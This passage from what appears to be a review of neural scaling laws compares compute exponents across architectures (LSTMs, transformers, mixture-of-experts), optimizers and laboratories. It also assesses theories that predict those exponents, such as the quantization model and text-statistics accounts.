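The transformer's advantage over the LSTM is therefore a steeper slope. Halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times the compute with the transformer's exponent of 0.093 and about 31,000 times with the LSTM's 0.067. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. With the fitted exponents, this ratio grows about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute. The transformer's larger coefficient A does not put it at a disadvantage in this range, because A is the reducible loss extrapolated back to a single operation.

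The fitting error on each exponent is at most 0.001, far smaller than the difference of 0.026 between the families. The larger uncertainties come from the experiment's scale and design. Losses of 4.4 to 5.3 are very high by practical standards. The vocabulary table also holds a large share of the parameters, about 94 percent in the largest LSTM and 44 percent in the largest transformer, calculated from the published dimensions. Using their way of counting compute, Ferbach and colleagues showed that a large output layer steepens the slope of small models, so both exponents may be lower at practical scale.

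Other design choices could favour either architecture. The context was only 128 tokens long, which should help the LSTM if its weakness is in later tokens. But training traced the LSTM's errors back through only 32 tokens, so it could not easily learn longer connections. Tuning may also be uneven. Removing dropout, a standard LSTM setting, lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9, and Gundlach and colleagues found very little literature on how to scale LSTMs. They accept that searching more training settings at every size might improve the LSTM's scaling. However, their two-layer LSTMs did worse than one-layer LSTMs at all sizes and had a lower exponent.

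The direction of the result has some outside support, since Droppo and Elibol (2021) also found steeper scaling for transformers than for LSTMs in acoustic models for speech. The size of the difference is much less certain. The largest transformer in the experiment used about 2 × 10^17 operations, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 1.3 × 10^22, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023. They estimate that total algorithmic progress since 2012 is 3,360-fold, but the estimate ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold if the gap between the exponents is 25 percent wider or narrower.

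The components added to transformers after 2017 made little difference to the slope. The exponent was 0.093 with them and 0.089 without them. Taken literally, this difference would make the modern transformer's compute advantage grow by about 11 percent with each tenfold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues treat the two exponents as equal, which is reasonable because small tuning errors could produce a difference of this size. In separate tests on a small transformer, most single components gave a compute multiplier below 2. The gains also overlapped, as all the changes together, including the move from LSTMs, gave a multiplier of 7.9, while multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7.

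### Other architectures and looped models

In 2022 Tay, Dehghani and colleagues compared ten architectures, including several modified transformers, and found that the best one at a small scale was often not the best at a larger one. Loss curves with the same floor and exponent never cross, so a change of ranking is evidence that architecture affects more than the coefficient. The evidence is weak, because reusing a training recipe tuned for one size at another can also make curves cross.

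State-space models are a modern form of recurrent network that processes long texts with less computation than attention. Gu and Dao's Mamba, the best known, matched a strong transformer recipe in 2023 for models from about 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. This suggests that reading text sequentially with a fixed-size memory does not necessarily lead to the LSTM's low exponent. But a 5 percent difference in γ would be hard to see over a tenfold range of sizes.

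A looped transformer passes the text through the same layers several times. With T passes, the compute is about 6·T·N·D, so a developer can spend more compute on each token without adding parameters. Suppose that the size term of the loss becomes

A / (N^α · T^δ)

where δ measures how much extra passes help. For a given amount of compute per token, the product N·T is fixed, and the size term can be rewritten as A/((N·T)^α · T^(δ−α)). If δ is smaller than α, every additional pass raises the loss compared with spending the same compute on more parameters, and the frontier consists of ordinary models with T = 1. Looping then saves memory but leaves γ unchanged. Only if δ is larger than α can looping improve the frontier. Kaplan and colleagues tried several versions in 2020 and found that reusing layers gave a slightly lower loss at equal parameter count and a slightly higher one at equal compute,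 which points to a δ below α. Their looped models were small and used early recipes, so better training methods could change the answer.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model does the opposite of looping and adds parameters without adding much compute. It replaces the feed-forward layer in a transformer block with several parallel copies, called experts, and a small router sends each token to one or a few of them. The total number of parameters can be many times the number active for any one token. The approximation C = 6ND holds only if N counts active parameters, and a scaling law that uses total parameters will have a different size exponent.

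In 2022 Clark and colleagues concluded that mixture-of-experts models are more efficient than ordinary, dense ones only up to a certain size. They had trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens, and *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024) points out that their scaling law holds only for that amount of data. With a fixed dataset, the data term does not shrink as models grow, so an architecture that reduces the size term must lose its advantage, even if it would keep it with enough data.

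Later laws include the data term and add variables for the experts. *Scaling Laws Across Model Architectures* (2024) uses the formula

L = E + A/(N^α · M^δ) + B/D^β

where N is the compute spent per token, M is the number of experts, and δ is a new exponent. The formula covers models with fewer than 100 experts. With M fixed, the experts only divide the coefficient A by M^δ, so α, β and γ stay the same. The model behaves like a dense one with M^(δ/α) times as many active parameters at no extra compute, and the compute multiplier is therefore M^(δ/α) at every scale. If eight experts give a multiplier of 2, the value that Gundlach and colleagues took from the literature for mixture-of-experts models, δ is one third of α.

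The exponent changes if a developer increases the number of experts M in proportion to N, because the size term then falls as N^(−(α+δ)). With α = 0.34, β = 0.28 and δ at one third of α, γ would rise from 0.154 to 0.173. But total parameters would grow as the square of active parameters, and memory would soon run out. The benefit of more experts also shrinks as models get larger, which is why *Scaling Laws Across Model Architectures* adds an interaction term to Clark and colleagues' older law. Any improvement in γ would therefore be temporary.

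*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) treats chip memory as a limit alongside compute. Its law depends on active parameters, tokens and the number of experts. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) adds the number of experts active per token and the share of experts that process every token. Increasing either can help up to a point and then hurt, and the best value of one depends on the others. Each such variable is another way for a study to miss the frontier, because the best configuration for small models may not be best for large ones. The measured γ would then differ from the frontier's, as it does when a study uses one vocabulary size for all models.

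Theory also predicts that using experts changes the coefficients but not the exponents. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives the same exponents as for dense networks when N counts active parameters. Choosing among the experts adds an overhead proportional to k·log(eM/k), where M is the total number of experts and k is the number active per token. With one active expert, raising M from 8 to 64 increases this overhead by only about two thirds. The overhead affects the point at which a mixture-of-experts model overtakes a dense one, but it grows too slowly to act as a change of exponent.

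*Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) gives the clearest evidence for a change. Upcycling converts a trained dense model into a mixture of experts and continues training. For a dense model of 0.1 billion parameters, the paper fits one exponent to the tokens used before conversion and another to the tokens used afterwards.

| Experts | Active per token | Exponent, tokens before conversion | Exponent, tokens after conversion |
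|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

The number of experts barely affects the exponents, but activating two instead of one lowers both by about a third. If β changed that much in the Chinchilla form, from 0.29 to 0.19 with α at 0.34, γ would drop from 0.157 to 0.122. A simpler explanation is that all four fits keep the model size fixed, so the size term is a constant that the fit cannot separate from the floor. Models with one active expert have less active capacity and should level off at a higher loss, and a higher plateau raises the fitted exponent, as in the table. Testing this would take several model sizes for each number of active experts.

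### Optimizers that shift the curve

The standard optimizer, AdamW, keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and scales each parameter's update separately, while plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves every parameter in proportion to its current gradient. Ramani and Jain found very different size exponents for simple and more sophisticated optimizers in a random-feature model. In transformers, Gundlach and colleagues found little difference in slope between SGD with momentum and AdamW, though their SGD runs were less stable and they could hardly scale them with batches of more than 128 sequences.

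The newer alternatives to AdamW treat each weight matrix as a whole. Muon, the most widely used of these, makes each matrix's update approximately orthogonal, which moves the weights by similar amounts in all directions. Wen, Hall and colleagues compared 11 optimizers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, with 20 to 160 training tokens per parameter (*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, 2026). They tuned every optimizer separately, changing one setting at a time until no change helped. For the largest models, they extrapolated the best settings from the smaller ones.

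Careful tuning of AdamW removed most of the advantage that earlier papers had reported for new optimizers. Tuning only the learning rate of a common AdamW baseline made it almost twice as fast, as large a speedup as many of those papers had claimed. Against the tuned baseline, no other optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast, and the matrix-based optimizers' speedup fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. Speedup here is the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss at the same model size, divided by the number the other optimizer used.

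A shrinking speedup suggests that Muon has a lower exponent. Wen and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla form to 16 runs for AdamW and for Muon. The table adds the γ and allocation exponent *a* implied by their constants, and the predicted losses at 20 tokens per parameter.

| | α | β | E | γ | *a* | Loss at 1.2 billion parameters | Loss at 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.156 | 0.280 | 1.73 | 0.100 | 0.64 | 2.902 | 2.571 |
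| Muon | 0.186 | 0.207 | 1.81 | 0.098 | 0.53 | 2.886 | 2.573 |

α and β differ considerably, but the two compute exponents are only 2 percent apart. From these fits, Wen and colleagues predict that Muon will be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. The predicted difference is about 0.002 nats. The typical error of the fits is 0.003 for AdamW and 0.005 for Muon, so the prediction amounts to a tie. The fitted floors differ by 0.07, although both optimizers trained on the same text and should share a floor. A joint fit with a single floor could easily reverse the order at 7 billion.

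The fitted frontiers also lie outside the data. At the budgets of the largest runs, the constants imply that the best models would use only about three to five tokens per parameter, but no run used fewer than 20. The agreement between 0.100 and 0.098 is therefore partly an extrapolation. More directly, the measured loss at 20 tokens per parameter fell from 3.529 to 3.110 with AdamW and from 3.464 to 3.073 with Muon as models grew from 130 million to 520 million parameters. Compute rises 16-fold, which gives average total-loss exponents of 0.046 and 0.043. At 160 tokens per parameter, the exponents are 0.041 and 0.040. Muon's curve looks slightly shallower, but the difference almost disappears when the models train for longer.

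Research groups disagree about whether Muon's advantage shrinks as models grow. According to a survey by Ferbach and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found a consistent speedup of 1.3 to 1.4 times for matrix-based optimizers. The total-loss exponents in Qiu's study were 0.049 to 0.051 for all the optimizers. Qiu and colleagues used a systematic rule to carry settings from small models to large ones. Wen and colleagues also extrapolated their settings, but at 1.2 billion parameters they checked the extrapolation with a full search only for AdamW. An imperfect setting for Muon at that size would have made its advantage appear to shrink.

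Ferbach and colleagues compared AdamW, Muon and three optimizers that use a longer history of gradients. ADEMAMIX keeps an additional, slower average of past gradients. ADANA, their own design, averages over a period that grows during training, and DANA-STAR-MK4 is a version with safeguards against instability. They fitted each optimizer's results with both their broken power law and a single power law, using a shared floor in each case.

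| Optimizer | Steep exponent | Gentle exponent | Single exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.211 | 0.030 | 0.074 |
| ADANA | 0.217 | 0.030 | 0.075 |
| DANA-STAR-MK4 | 0.217 | 0.030 | 0.077 |
| Muon | 0.217 | 0.029 | 0.073 |
| ADEMAMIX | 0.218 | 0.029 | 0.074 |

The optimizers' steep exponents lie within about 3 percent of one another, and their single exponents within about 5 percent. Changing the assumed floor moved AdamW's single exponent by far more, from 0.048 to 0.074. Ferbach and colleagues conclude in an appendix that the optimizers differ by a vertical shift. But in the main text they report that ADANA's advantage over AdamW grows with scale, until it needs about 40 percent less compute, while the advantages of Muon and ADEMAMIX shrink.

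The two statements about ADANA are compatible if the loss curve is a broken power law. ADANA's coefficient on the gentle term is 2.64 and AdamW's is 2.68, so ADANA's loss is lower by a nearly constant amount. Because the curve flattens as compute grows, the compute multiplier, meaning how many times ADANA's compute AdamW needs to reach the same loss, rises with scale. The published constants, which are rounded, give a multiplier of roughly 1.15 for the smallest model and 1.5 for one with 2.6 billion parameters. So if the curve has two terms, a rising multiplier is not enough to show that an optimizer has a better exponent.

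One change to the recipe seems to have had a larger effect than any of these optimizers. In a 2025 study by Dey and colleagues, cited by Ferbach and colleagues, the total-loss exponent was 0.056 with CompleteP, a method for scaling a model's initial values and other settings with its size, and 0.051 with an older method. With that 10 percent difference, CompleteP's compute advantage at equal loss would grow by about a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute. Both exponents come from fits without a loss floor. The difference may mainly reflect the older method's poorer settings at large sizes, which would make its measured curve too shallow.

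### A proof that an optimizer can change an exponent

Ferbach, Everett and colleagues (2025) asked in *Dimension-Adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* whether any choice of settings could beat SGD's exponents. They studied a random-feature model in which each example is a long list of random numbers, and the j-th number has typical size j^(−ρ). The larger ρ is, the more the first few numbers dominate. The target is a fixed weighted sum of the list. The model receives only d random mixtures of the numbers, where d is its parameter count, and trains on each example once.

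SGD is often used with momentum, which adds an average of recent gradients to each update. Ordinary momentum averages over a fixed number of steps, for example about ten. During a long run with small batches, the gradient hardly changes in ten steps, so the average has the same effect as a larger learning rate. Ferbach and colleagues showed that SGD with ordinary momentum has exactly the same exponents as SGD without it.

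Their method, DANA, averages over a period that grows in proportion to the number of steps taken so far. Such a long average also accumulates the random noise in the gradients, and without a correction the run diverges. DANA therefore multiplies the average by a factor that shrinks with the step number t as (1+t)^(−κ). In the analysis, the loss depends on t only through an effective training time. For SGD this time is proportional to t. For DANA it contains the term

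(∫₀ᵗ (1+s)^(−κ/2) ds)²

which grows as t^(2−κ). If κ is below 1, this grows faster than t. A part of the loss that falls as t^(−σ) under SGD then falls as t^(−σ(2−κ)) under DANA, so its exponent on training data is larger by a factor of 2 − κ.

Training is stable only if κ is at least 1/(2ρ), up to details at the boundary, so the improvement requires 2ρ to be greater than 1. With ρ = 1, κ can be close to 0.5, and the data exponent can be almost 50 percent higher than under SGD. The proof concerns simplified differential equations for the average course of training, which closely matched simulated runs of the actual algorithms. Ferbach and colleagues left open whether any method can beat SGD's exponents when 2ρ is below 1.

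They then trained LSTMs on text with several values of κ. As the theory predicts, training diverged when κ was too small, and the exponent approached SGD's as κ neared 1. The exponent was highest at κ = 0.7, where it was clearly above SGD's. This is the best evidence that the effect exists outside the simple model, but the comparison is between DANA and SGD. Developers train language models with AdamW, so a practical gain would have to be measured against AdamW.

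ADANA, the version for transformers, provides that comparison. Its best κ was 0.85. If the theory carried over unchanged, the data exponent would be 15 percent higher than AdamW's. Only part of any increase in compute goes into data, so with an equal split γ would rise by about 7 percent. That would raise AdamW's steep exponent from 0.211 to about 0.226 and its gentle one from 0.030 to about 0.032. The measured values for ADANA are 0.217 and 0.030, closer to no change than to the prediction. But two fits to the same AdamW runs gave steep exponents of 0.191 and 0.211, so an experiment of this size could not have settled the question.

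The theorem also assumes small batches, and most of the transformer runs used only 65,536 tokens per update. In a test with eight times as many, ADANA's advantage grew steadily with model size and eventually exceeded Muon's. However, ADANA started from a poor position because the smallest model made only 1,743 updates. Oversized batches had raised the losses of Kaplan and colleagues' small models in the same way, and inflated losses in small models make a scaling curve look steeper than it is.

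## Do different laboratories measure the same exponents?

Laboratories that fit the total loss as a power law in compute mostly get an exponent close to 0.05. When they also fit a loss floor, their exponents range from about 0.07 to 0.15. The agreement on the total-loss exponent is weak evidence about the compute exponent γ, because the studies cover similar ranges of loss and share much of their data and methods.

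### The published values

Ferbach and colleagues collected published exponents in an appendix to their optimizer paper. Besides the results of Kaplan, Hoffmann, Porian and Qiu, the collection covers OpenAI's GPT-3 (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020) and GPT-4 (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023), and the language model that DeepSeek described in 2024. Three more entries date from 2025. Charles, Teston and colleagues studied how to train one model across distant data centres (*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*). Dey, Zhang and colleagues introduced the scaling method CompleteP (*Don't be lazy*). McLeish and colleagues trained the Gemstones, a family of models that differ in width and depth.

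An asterisk marks a value that Ferbach and colleagues extracted from another group's figure.

| Study | Training text | Compute counted | Exponent, no floor | Exponent above a floor | Largest run (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | WebText2 | without embeddings | 0.050 | – | 10^21 |
| *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, GPT-3, 2020 | web pages, books, Wikipedia | without embeddings | 0.048 | – | 3 × 10^23 |
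| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | MassiveText | all parameters | 0.05 | 0.154 | 3 × 10^21 |
| OpenAI, GPT-4, 2023 | undisclosed | undisclosed | 0.067* | 0.120* | over 10^24 |
| DeepSeek, 2024 | in-house | with attention | 0.048* | – | 4 × 10^23 |
| Porian and colleagues, 2024 | OpenWebText2 | unclear | 0.050* | about 0.1 | under 10^20 |
| Charles and colleagues, 2025 | C4 | with output layer | 0.048 | – | 10^22 |
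| Dey and colleagues, 2025 | SlimPajama | full count | 0.051 to 0.056 | – | 4 × 10^20 |
| McLeish and colleagues, Gemstones, 2025 | Dolma | all parameters | 0.052* | unclear | 2 × 10^22 |
| Qiu and colleagues, 2025 | FineWeb | all parameters | 0.049 to 0.051* | – | 2 × 10^20 |
| Ferbach and colleagues, 2026 | FineWeb | all parameters | 0.048 | 0.074 | 10^21 |

Nearly all of these groups used Adam or its variant AdamW. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's optimizer, and Qiu's study also covers Muon.

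### Checking the entries

GPT-3's exponent comes from eight models of 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on 300 billion tokens, and six smaller ones with as few as 100,000 parameters. OpenAI plotted their loss against compute and found that Kaplan's power law continued for two more orders of magnitude with only slight deviations. The result is closer to an extension of the Kaplan study than to an independent replication, because OpenAI ran both studies, excluded embeddings from the compute in both, and drew 22 percent of GPT-3's training mix from WebText2, the dataset Kaplan used.

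Charles and colleagues fitted loss against model size, N, rather than compute. They trained seven models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter and tuned the learning rate and batch size for each. With ordinary training, the loss fell as N^(−0.095). Training on 20N tokens takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² compute, so the exponent on compute is half as large, or −0.048.

The losses published by Charles and colleagues also show the curve flattening. Between neighbouring models, the slope against compute falls from 0.052 for the smallest pair to 0.043 for the pair at 1.3 and 2.4 billion parameters. They later trained models of 4 and 10 billion parameters to test their predictions, and the slope between those two is 0.036. The fitted power law gives a loss of about 2.02 for the largest model, but the measured loss was 2.09. The two large models used extrapolated settings,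 which may explain part of the difference. But even without those models, a curve with a floor, drawn through three of the seven tuned losses, has a floor of about 0.9 and an exponent of about 0.07. These are close to the 1.05 and 0.074 that Ferbach and colleagues found on different text.

In the same study, the method for distant data centres trains several copies of a model and merges them every 30 updates. With eight copies, the exponent rose from 0.048 to 0.051, but the loss was higher than with ordinary training at every size in the fit. The exponent rose because this gap shrank from 3.9 percent for the smallest model to 1.1 percent for the largest.

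Ferbach and colleagues make two errors in this entry of the collection. They list it under compute without embeddings, but the published layer dimensions add up to the stated model sizes only if N includes a vocabulary table. They also put the largest run at about 33,000 petaflop-hours, but training a model of 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens takes about 3,300.

For CompleteP, Dey and colleagues fitted a power law without a floor to three points spanning a 256-fold range of compute, each the best of 7 to 10 model shapes. Their results support the exponent of 0.056 that Ferbach and colleagues list for CompleteP. For the deepest large model, they report losses of 2.386 with the older method and 2.330 with CompleteP, and a compute saving of 34.4 percent, which together imply an exponent of about 0.056.

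The older method's exponent of 0.051 does not fit the other results. Over a 256-fold range, a gap of 0.005 between two exponents changes the ratio of the losses by about 2.8 percent. At the largest size and the best shape, the older method's loss was 0.7 percent higher than CompleteP's, so with that gap it would have had to be about 2 percent lower than CompleteP's at the smallest size. But Dey and colleagues report that CompleteP had the lower loss at every size. They also trained the two smaller sizes on 200 tokens per parameter, and those losses give an exponent of 0.058 for both methods. For well-shaped models, CompleteP therefore seems to lower the loss curve without making it steeper.

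The Gemstones entry is less clear. Ferbach and colleagues list its exponent, 0.052, as fitted above a floor, but that value is typical of fits without one. They also report that the allocation exponent *a* for these models ranges from 0.46 to 0.80 depending on the fitting method, a range that includes both Kaplan's 0.73 and Hoffmann's 0.50. According to Dey and colleagues, the training recipe also put the deeper Gemstones at a disadvantage because its learning-rate rule did not keep deep models stable.

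### How OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss

The strongest published evidence that an exponent holds at large scale comes from GPT-4. OpenAI could not afford extensive tuning on a run of that size, so it wanted training methods that behaved predictably from small models to large ones. To test this, it trained smaller models by the same methods, the largest with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It measured their loss on its internal codebase, which was not in the training data, and fitted

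L(C) = a·C^b + c

where c is the floor and b is negative. OpenAI extended this curve to GPT-4's budget shortly after the run began, without using any partial results from it. GPT-4's final loss fell almost exactly on the curve.

OpenAI published the plot but withheld the constants, the model's size, its compute and its training data. Ferbach and colleagues extracted the points from the image with software and refitted them. A fit with a floor gave an exponent of 0.120, a floor of 0.92 bits per word and an R² of 0.9999. Without a floor, the exponent was 0.067 and R² fell to 0.96. The points span about ten orders of magnitude in compute, more than twice as many as Ferbach and colleagues' own runs, and a single exponent with a floor fits them all. This is evidence against a broken power law, at least for one company's recipe and one kind of text.

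The floor was essential to the prediction. If the runs were evenly spaced on the logarithmic axis, the two refits together imply that GPT-4's loss was about 1.2 bits per word. A straight line fitted only to the runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute would have predicted about 0.8, a third too low and below the fitted floor.

The successful prediction is weaker evidence for the exact exponent. On the refitted curve, the floor makes up about three quarters of GPT-4's loss. Changing the exponent by 10 percent over the last four orders of magnitude would therefore change the predicted loss by less than 3 percent, which is hard to see on a plot. The loss was also measured on code, so the exponent of 0.120 is not directly comparable with exponents for web text.

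### What the agreement near 0.05 shows

The total-loss exponent equals γ(L − E)/L, where E is the loss floor, so very different values of γ can produce the same total-loss exponent. An exponent of 0.05 at a loss of 2.5 is consistent with γ = 0.154 and a floor of 1.69, with γ = 0.10 and a floor of 1.25, or with γ = 0.05 and no floor. With a thousand times the compute, the loss would be 1.97, 1.88 or 1.77, respectively.

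The exponents are also similar because the laboratories measured them over similar ranges of loss. Charles and colleagues' losses run from 3.49 down to 2.09, and Dey's and Ferbach's largest models reach about 2.3 and 2.5. On the Chinchilla curve, the average slope between losses of 3.0 and 2.2 is 0.051, so any laboratory that trains on ordinary text and stops in this range should get a total-loss exponent near 0.05, even if its γ differs somewhat from Hoffmann's. GPT-4's points cover a far wider range and a different kind of text, and fitting them without a floor gives an exponent of 0.067.

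This explanation fits GPT-3 less well. Ferbach and colleagues quote the line 2.57·C^(−0.048) for GPT-3, with C in petaflop-days, which gives a loss of about 1.73 nats at GPT-3's compute budget. If the floor were 1.69, the curve would be almost flat by then, but OpenAI saw at most a slight bend. GPT-3's text and tokenizer differ from Hoffmann's, so its floor may be much lower. In that case, its data would be consistent with a γ below 0.154.

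The measurements are also less independent than one would expect from the number of studies. Most of the groups trained on filtered web pages with nearly the same optimizer. Charles, Dey and Ferbach all fixed the training data at 20 tokens per parameter, following Hoffmann, and Ferbach also copied Charles's rule for making models wider and deeper. Five of the eleven entries contain values that a single group extracted from figures.

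Some of the agreement depends on how each group counted compute. If both counts exclude embeddings and Kaplan's correction for batch size is removed, Kaplan's exponent is 0.057, about a third larger than the 0.043 found by Ferbach and colleagues.

No group in the table found a total-loss exponent as low as 0.03 or as high as 0.08 for ordinary text, so the agreement rules out large differences between laboratories in that exponent. If the floor were the same share of the loss in every study, the spread from 0.048 to 0.056 would mean that γ differs by at most about a sixth. But fits without a floor cannot determine that share, and the four fits with floors give γ as 0.074, about 0.1, 0.120 and 0.154, which differ by a factor of two. The text, compute range and fitting method vary among those four, so the gap cannot be attributed to the laboratories themselves.

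### DeepSeek and the largest runs

According to Videau and colleagues, leading laboratories rely almost exclusively on power laws in compute alone to project the loss of their largest runs. They usually keep the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed. DeepSeek also fixed this ratio when it fitted L = A·C^a + E, where *a* is the exponent on compute, not the allocation exponent. The 0.048 in the table comes from Ferbach and colleagues, not DeepSeek. They fitted a power law without a floor to points they had read from a figure. Their fit has an R² of 0.983, compared with 0.9992 for the Gemstones. The lower value could reflect errors in reading the figure or a bend in the curve.

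DeepSeek also measured model size differently. It used the operations needed per token, leaving out the embeddings but including the cost of attention, and reported that this gave better extrapolations from small models to large ones. In the count that Ferbach and colleagues use, attention adds a share of

sequence length / (6 × model width)

to the other operations. For texts of 2,048 tokens, that is 67 percent for a model 512 units wide and 8 percent for one 4,096 wide. Leaving attention out therefore understates the compute of small models most and makes the loss curve look too shallow. With this measure, DeepSeek found that the best model size grows as C^0.524, so with ten times the compute, the operations per token should grow 3.3-fold and the training tokens 3.0-fold.

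A company can use a fit along a fixed ratio to check whether its next run is on track, but the fit cannot separate the size exponent α from the data exponent β. It gives the loss on the frontier only if the chosen ratio is close to the best one at every scale.

Published evidence is scarcest for the runs that used the most compute. The three largest runs in the table are GPT-3, DeepSeek and GPT-4, and the exponents for DeepSeek and GPT-4 come from images. None of the studies from 2025 and 2026 goes beyond about 2 × 10^22 operations, roughly a sixteenth of GPT-3's compute. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce and those from small models unreliable. Llama 3.1 used about 1,900 times as much compute as the largest of the recent studies, so applying their exponents to a run of that size means extrapolating over more than three orders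 of magnitude. OpenAI extrapolated across four for GPT-4, but with constants fitted to its own recipe.

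## Does theory predict fixed exponents?

Theorists have not settled whether the exponents are fixed. Liu and Gore's universality view predicts exponents of 1/3 for parameters, 1/3 for data and 1/6 for compute. These values fit several well-known sets of runs, but quite different exponents fit some of the same runs about as well. The rival data view derives the exponents from regularities in the training text. It has predicted them correctly only for small models, whose exponents are lower than those from the Chinchilla fits.

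### Patterns learned in order of frequency

The best-known version of the data view treats knowledge as a collection of separate pieces, which Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, call quanta. One quantum might be the rule for continuing a numbered list, another a single fact. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and training adds the most often used ones first. Michaud and colleagues assume that the k-th quantum matters for a share of tokens proportional to k^(−(1+α)), and that each quantum removes the same amount of loss from the tokens where it matters. A model with the first n quanta still pays for all the others:

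L − E ∝ Σ k^(−(1+α)) over all k > n, which is roughly proportional to n^(−α)

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and α is the size exponent. For data, the model needs some minimum number of examples of a quantum to learn it. With D tokens, the rarest quantum it can learn satisfies D·n^(−(1+α)) = constant. So n grows as D^(1/(1+α)), and the data exponent is

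β = α/(1+α)

If a developer wastes neither parameters nor tokens, the two limits on n are equal, so C grows as N^(2+α) and γ = α/(2+α). With α = 0.34, the model predicts β = 0.25 and γ = 0.145, close to the 0.28 and 0.154 of Hoffmann and colleagues. But it also requires β to be smaller than α, and in several fits β is larger. Epoch AI's refit of the Chinchilla runs has an α of 0.348 and a β of 0.366, which is more than four standard errors above the predicted 0.26. Kaplan's exponents, fitted without a loss floor, are also larger for data (0.095) than for size (0.076).

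Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial problem made of 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Small networks learned each subtask abruptly, and the average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly, with roughly the predicted exponents. For the Pythia language models, the loss gave a size exponent of 0.083, so the theory predicts that the frequencies of the quanta fall with rank k as k^(−1.083). To estimate those frequencies, they grouped 10,000 tokens by how similarly each token's prediction error would change the smallest model's parameters, and found that group sizes fell with a slope of −1.24. They put the uncertainty of that slope at 0.2 or more, so the slope is compatible with any size exponent from 0.04 to 0.44, a range that includes nearly every published value. Their 0.083 also comes from a fit without a floor.

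"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" describes the assumption that quanta are discrete as probably its riskiest. On most tokens, the loss improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once, so if quanta are discrete, each such token would have to depend on many of them.

### Directions and surfaces in the data

Other data theories replace quanta with directions in which the inputs vary. A linear network learns each direction at a speed proportional to the variance along it. If the kth largest variance is proportional to k^(−(1+α)), the network has learned about t^(1/(1+α)) directions after t steps, and the remaining variance falls as t^(−α/(1+α)), the same exponent as in the quantization model. Some researchers infer that the dataset determines the exponents, so every sufficiently expressive architecture will have the same ones. Architecture would then affect only the coefficients,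 as Liu and Gore also hold. The lower exponent that Gundlach and colleagues measured for LSTMs contradicts this unless LSTMs are not expressive enough, which the theory gives no separate way to test.

The data-manifold account, which Sharma and Kaplan proposed, starts from geometry. Real inputs have many coordinates but may lie close to a surface (a manifold) of much lower dimension d. A model with N parameters can divide that surface into roughly N patches, each about N^(−1/d) across. If it fits a straight line within each patch, its error grows as the square of the patch's width, and a squared-error loss grows as the fourth power:

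L − E ∝ N^(−4/d)

A size exponent of 0.34 would correspond to a surface of about 12 dimensions. Bahri and colleagues extended the account to dataset size. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov point out in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that the account is awkward to apply to text, because text is a sequence of discrete tokens with no obvious surface.

The accounts can be compatible. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) describes a single model of data that behaves like the quantization model in one range of its settings. In another range, the loss is limited by how well the network can approximate the data distribution.

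### An exponent predicted from the text

None of these theories predicts an exponent for a particular corpus in advance, but Cagnetta and colleagues predict the data exponent from two statistics of the text.

One is how fast the correlation between two tokens fades as the distance n between them grows. They find that it falls roughly as n^(−c). The other is how much a longer context helps. The uncertainty about the next token, given the n tokens before it, falls toward its limit as n^(−h). (Cagnetta and colleagues write β for c and γ for h.)

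A corpus of D tokens contains sampling noise of order D^(−1/2), so a model can detect a correlation only if it is stronger than that. The longest useful context, n*, therefore satisfies

n*^(−c) = D^(−1/2), or n* = D^(1/(2c))

If the model quickly learns to use everything within that context, the remaining loss comes from the text beyond it and falls as n*^(−h). The data exponent is then

β = h/(2c)

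| Corpus | h | c | Predicted β |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

Cagnetta and colleagues trained transformers on slices of each corpus, with enough parameters and compute that only the amount of text limited them. The slope of the loss matched the prediction within the error ranges for up to the first 10 of 12 points on TinyStories and all 8 on WikiText. The theory also implies that the loss curves for different context lengths should fall on a single curve after rescaling by h and c, and they largely did.

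No other theory here predicts a slope from text statistics with no constant left to adjust. However, the test had to estimate h with trained models because there are too many possible contexts to count. Several architectures gave consistent values. The predicted difference between the two corpora is only about one and a half times its uncertainty, so the experiment supports the general size of β better than its dependence on the text. The useful context also reached only a few tens of tokens.

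Both predictions are well below the Chinchilla value of 0.28. Combined with a size exponent of 0.34, they would give a γ of 0.10 to 0.12. Part of the gap may arise because Cagnetta and colleagues rescaled the whole loss without subtracting a floor, so their exponents appear to be closer to total-loss exponents. If a floor made up about a third of the loss on TinyStories and half on WikiText, a data exponent of 0.28 above the floor would produce the slopes they observed.

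### Exponents from the output layer, the width and the depth

The universality view rests on three earlier papers by Liu and co-authors, one each on training time, width and depth.

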